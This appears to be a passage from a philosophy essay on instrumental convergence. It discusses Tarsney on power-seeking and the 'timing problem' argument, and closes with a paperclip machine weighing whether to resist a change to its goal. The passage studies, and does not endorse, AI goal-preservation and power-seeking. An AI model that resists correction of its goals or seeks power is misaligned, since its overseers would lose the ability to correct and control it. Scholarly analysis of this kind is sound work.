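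Suppose a councillor in the town with the empty plot must sign one of two contracts. The first lets her choose later between a garden and a hospital, and the second commits her to a monument. If her utilities are random and all different, each project is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a 2/3 chance that she will do better to sign the first. Keeping options open is useful for most of the ends she might have, but not all of them. Bruno, who likes the monument best, should sign the second.

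Now suppose that the second contract lets her choose between a monument and a library. Each contract leaves two options open, and we can't predict which she will sign unless we know something about what she wants. Tarsney proves more generally that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. He concludes that the claim that agents will seek power has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. It is more useful when an agent could gain near-absolute power. A contract that let the councillor build anything would be at least as good as any other, whatever she wanted.

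Other philosophers question different parts of the argument. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that it needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and considers whether existing accounts can support the argument. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also uses randomly chosen desires and finds that instrumental rationality favours options that leave less to chance. Gallow agrees with Bostrom that it also favours keeping one's desires.

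### The timing problem

Of the items on Bostrom's list, keeping one's desires matters most for the choice of ends. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has an instrumental reason to keep it. This creates a presumption against changing goals, though Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, and people who decide to have a child may expect to end up with new final goals.

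Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality, which they call "means-rationality", never requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish it from "ends-rationality", which is choosing ends for reasons. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she does nothing.

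The three philosophers conclude that Marian was never instrumentally irrational, because she never failed to achieve a goal she had at the time. On the first day she had the goal and was painting, and by the second day, when she wasn't painting, she no longer had it.

The critic replies that she was irrational on the first day. She wanted the wall to be blue, she knew it wouldn't be unless she pressed the button, and she didn't press it. Instrumental rationality depends on whether someone takes the means she believes are necessary to her goal, not on whether she achieves it, since anyone can be unlucky.

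The means-end requirement supports the critic here, since Marian is incoherent while she intends the wall to be blue without intending to press the button. But she can also become coherent by dropping her goal, as the shopper could by giving up on her groceries. The three philosophers are therefore right that an agent can abandon a goal without violating the requirement, but wrong if they think Marian can coherently keep her goal all day while arranging to lose it overnight.

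The view in "Instrumental Rationality and the Choice of Ultimate Goals" is easier to accept for some goals than for others. The paper also describes Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. One night she abandons the goal, and the next day she turns down a slice. This seems sensible, perhaps because most people want to eat cake only if they will still want it when it arrives. People who want their children to be safe usually want this even if they will later stop caring about it.

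Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips makes ten a day, and could switch its goal overnight and make ten cakes the next day instead. If it evaluates both days by the number of paperclips, keeping its goal is worth 20 and switching is worth only 10, so it should keep its goal. If it evaluates each day by the goal it has on that day, both options are worth 20 and it has no reason to resist the change. It maximises expected utility in either case. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that machines might protect their goals for other reasons. He denies only that a machine would be irrational if it didn't protect its goals.

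If he is right, Dung can't assume that a paperclip machine would keep its goal just because it is good at means-end reasoning. But a machine that could give up the goal of making paperclips without making a mistake could just as easily adopt the goal of counting sand.
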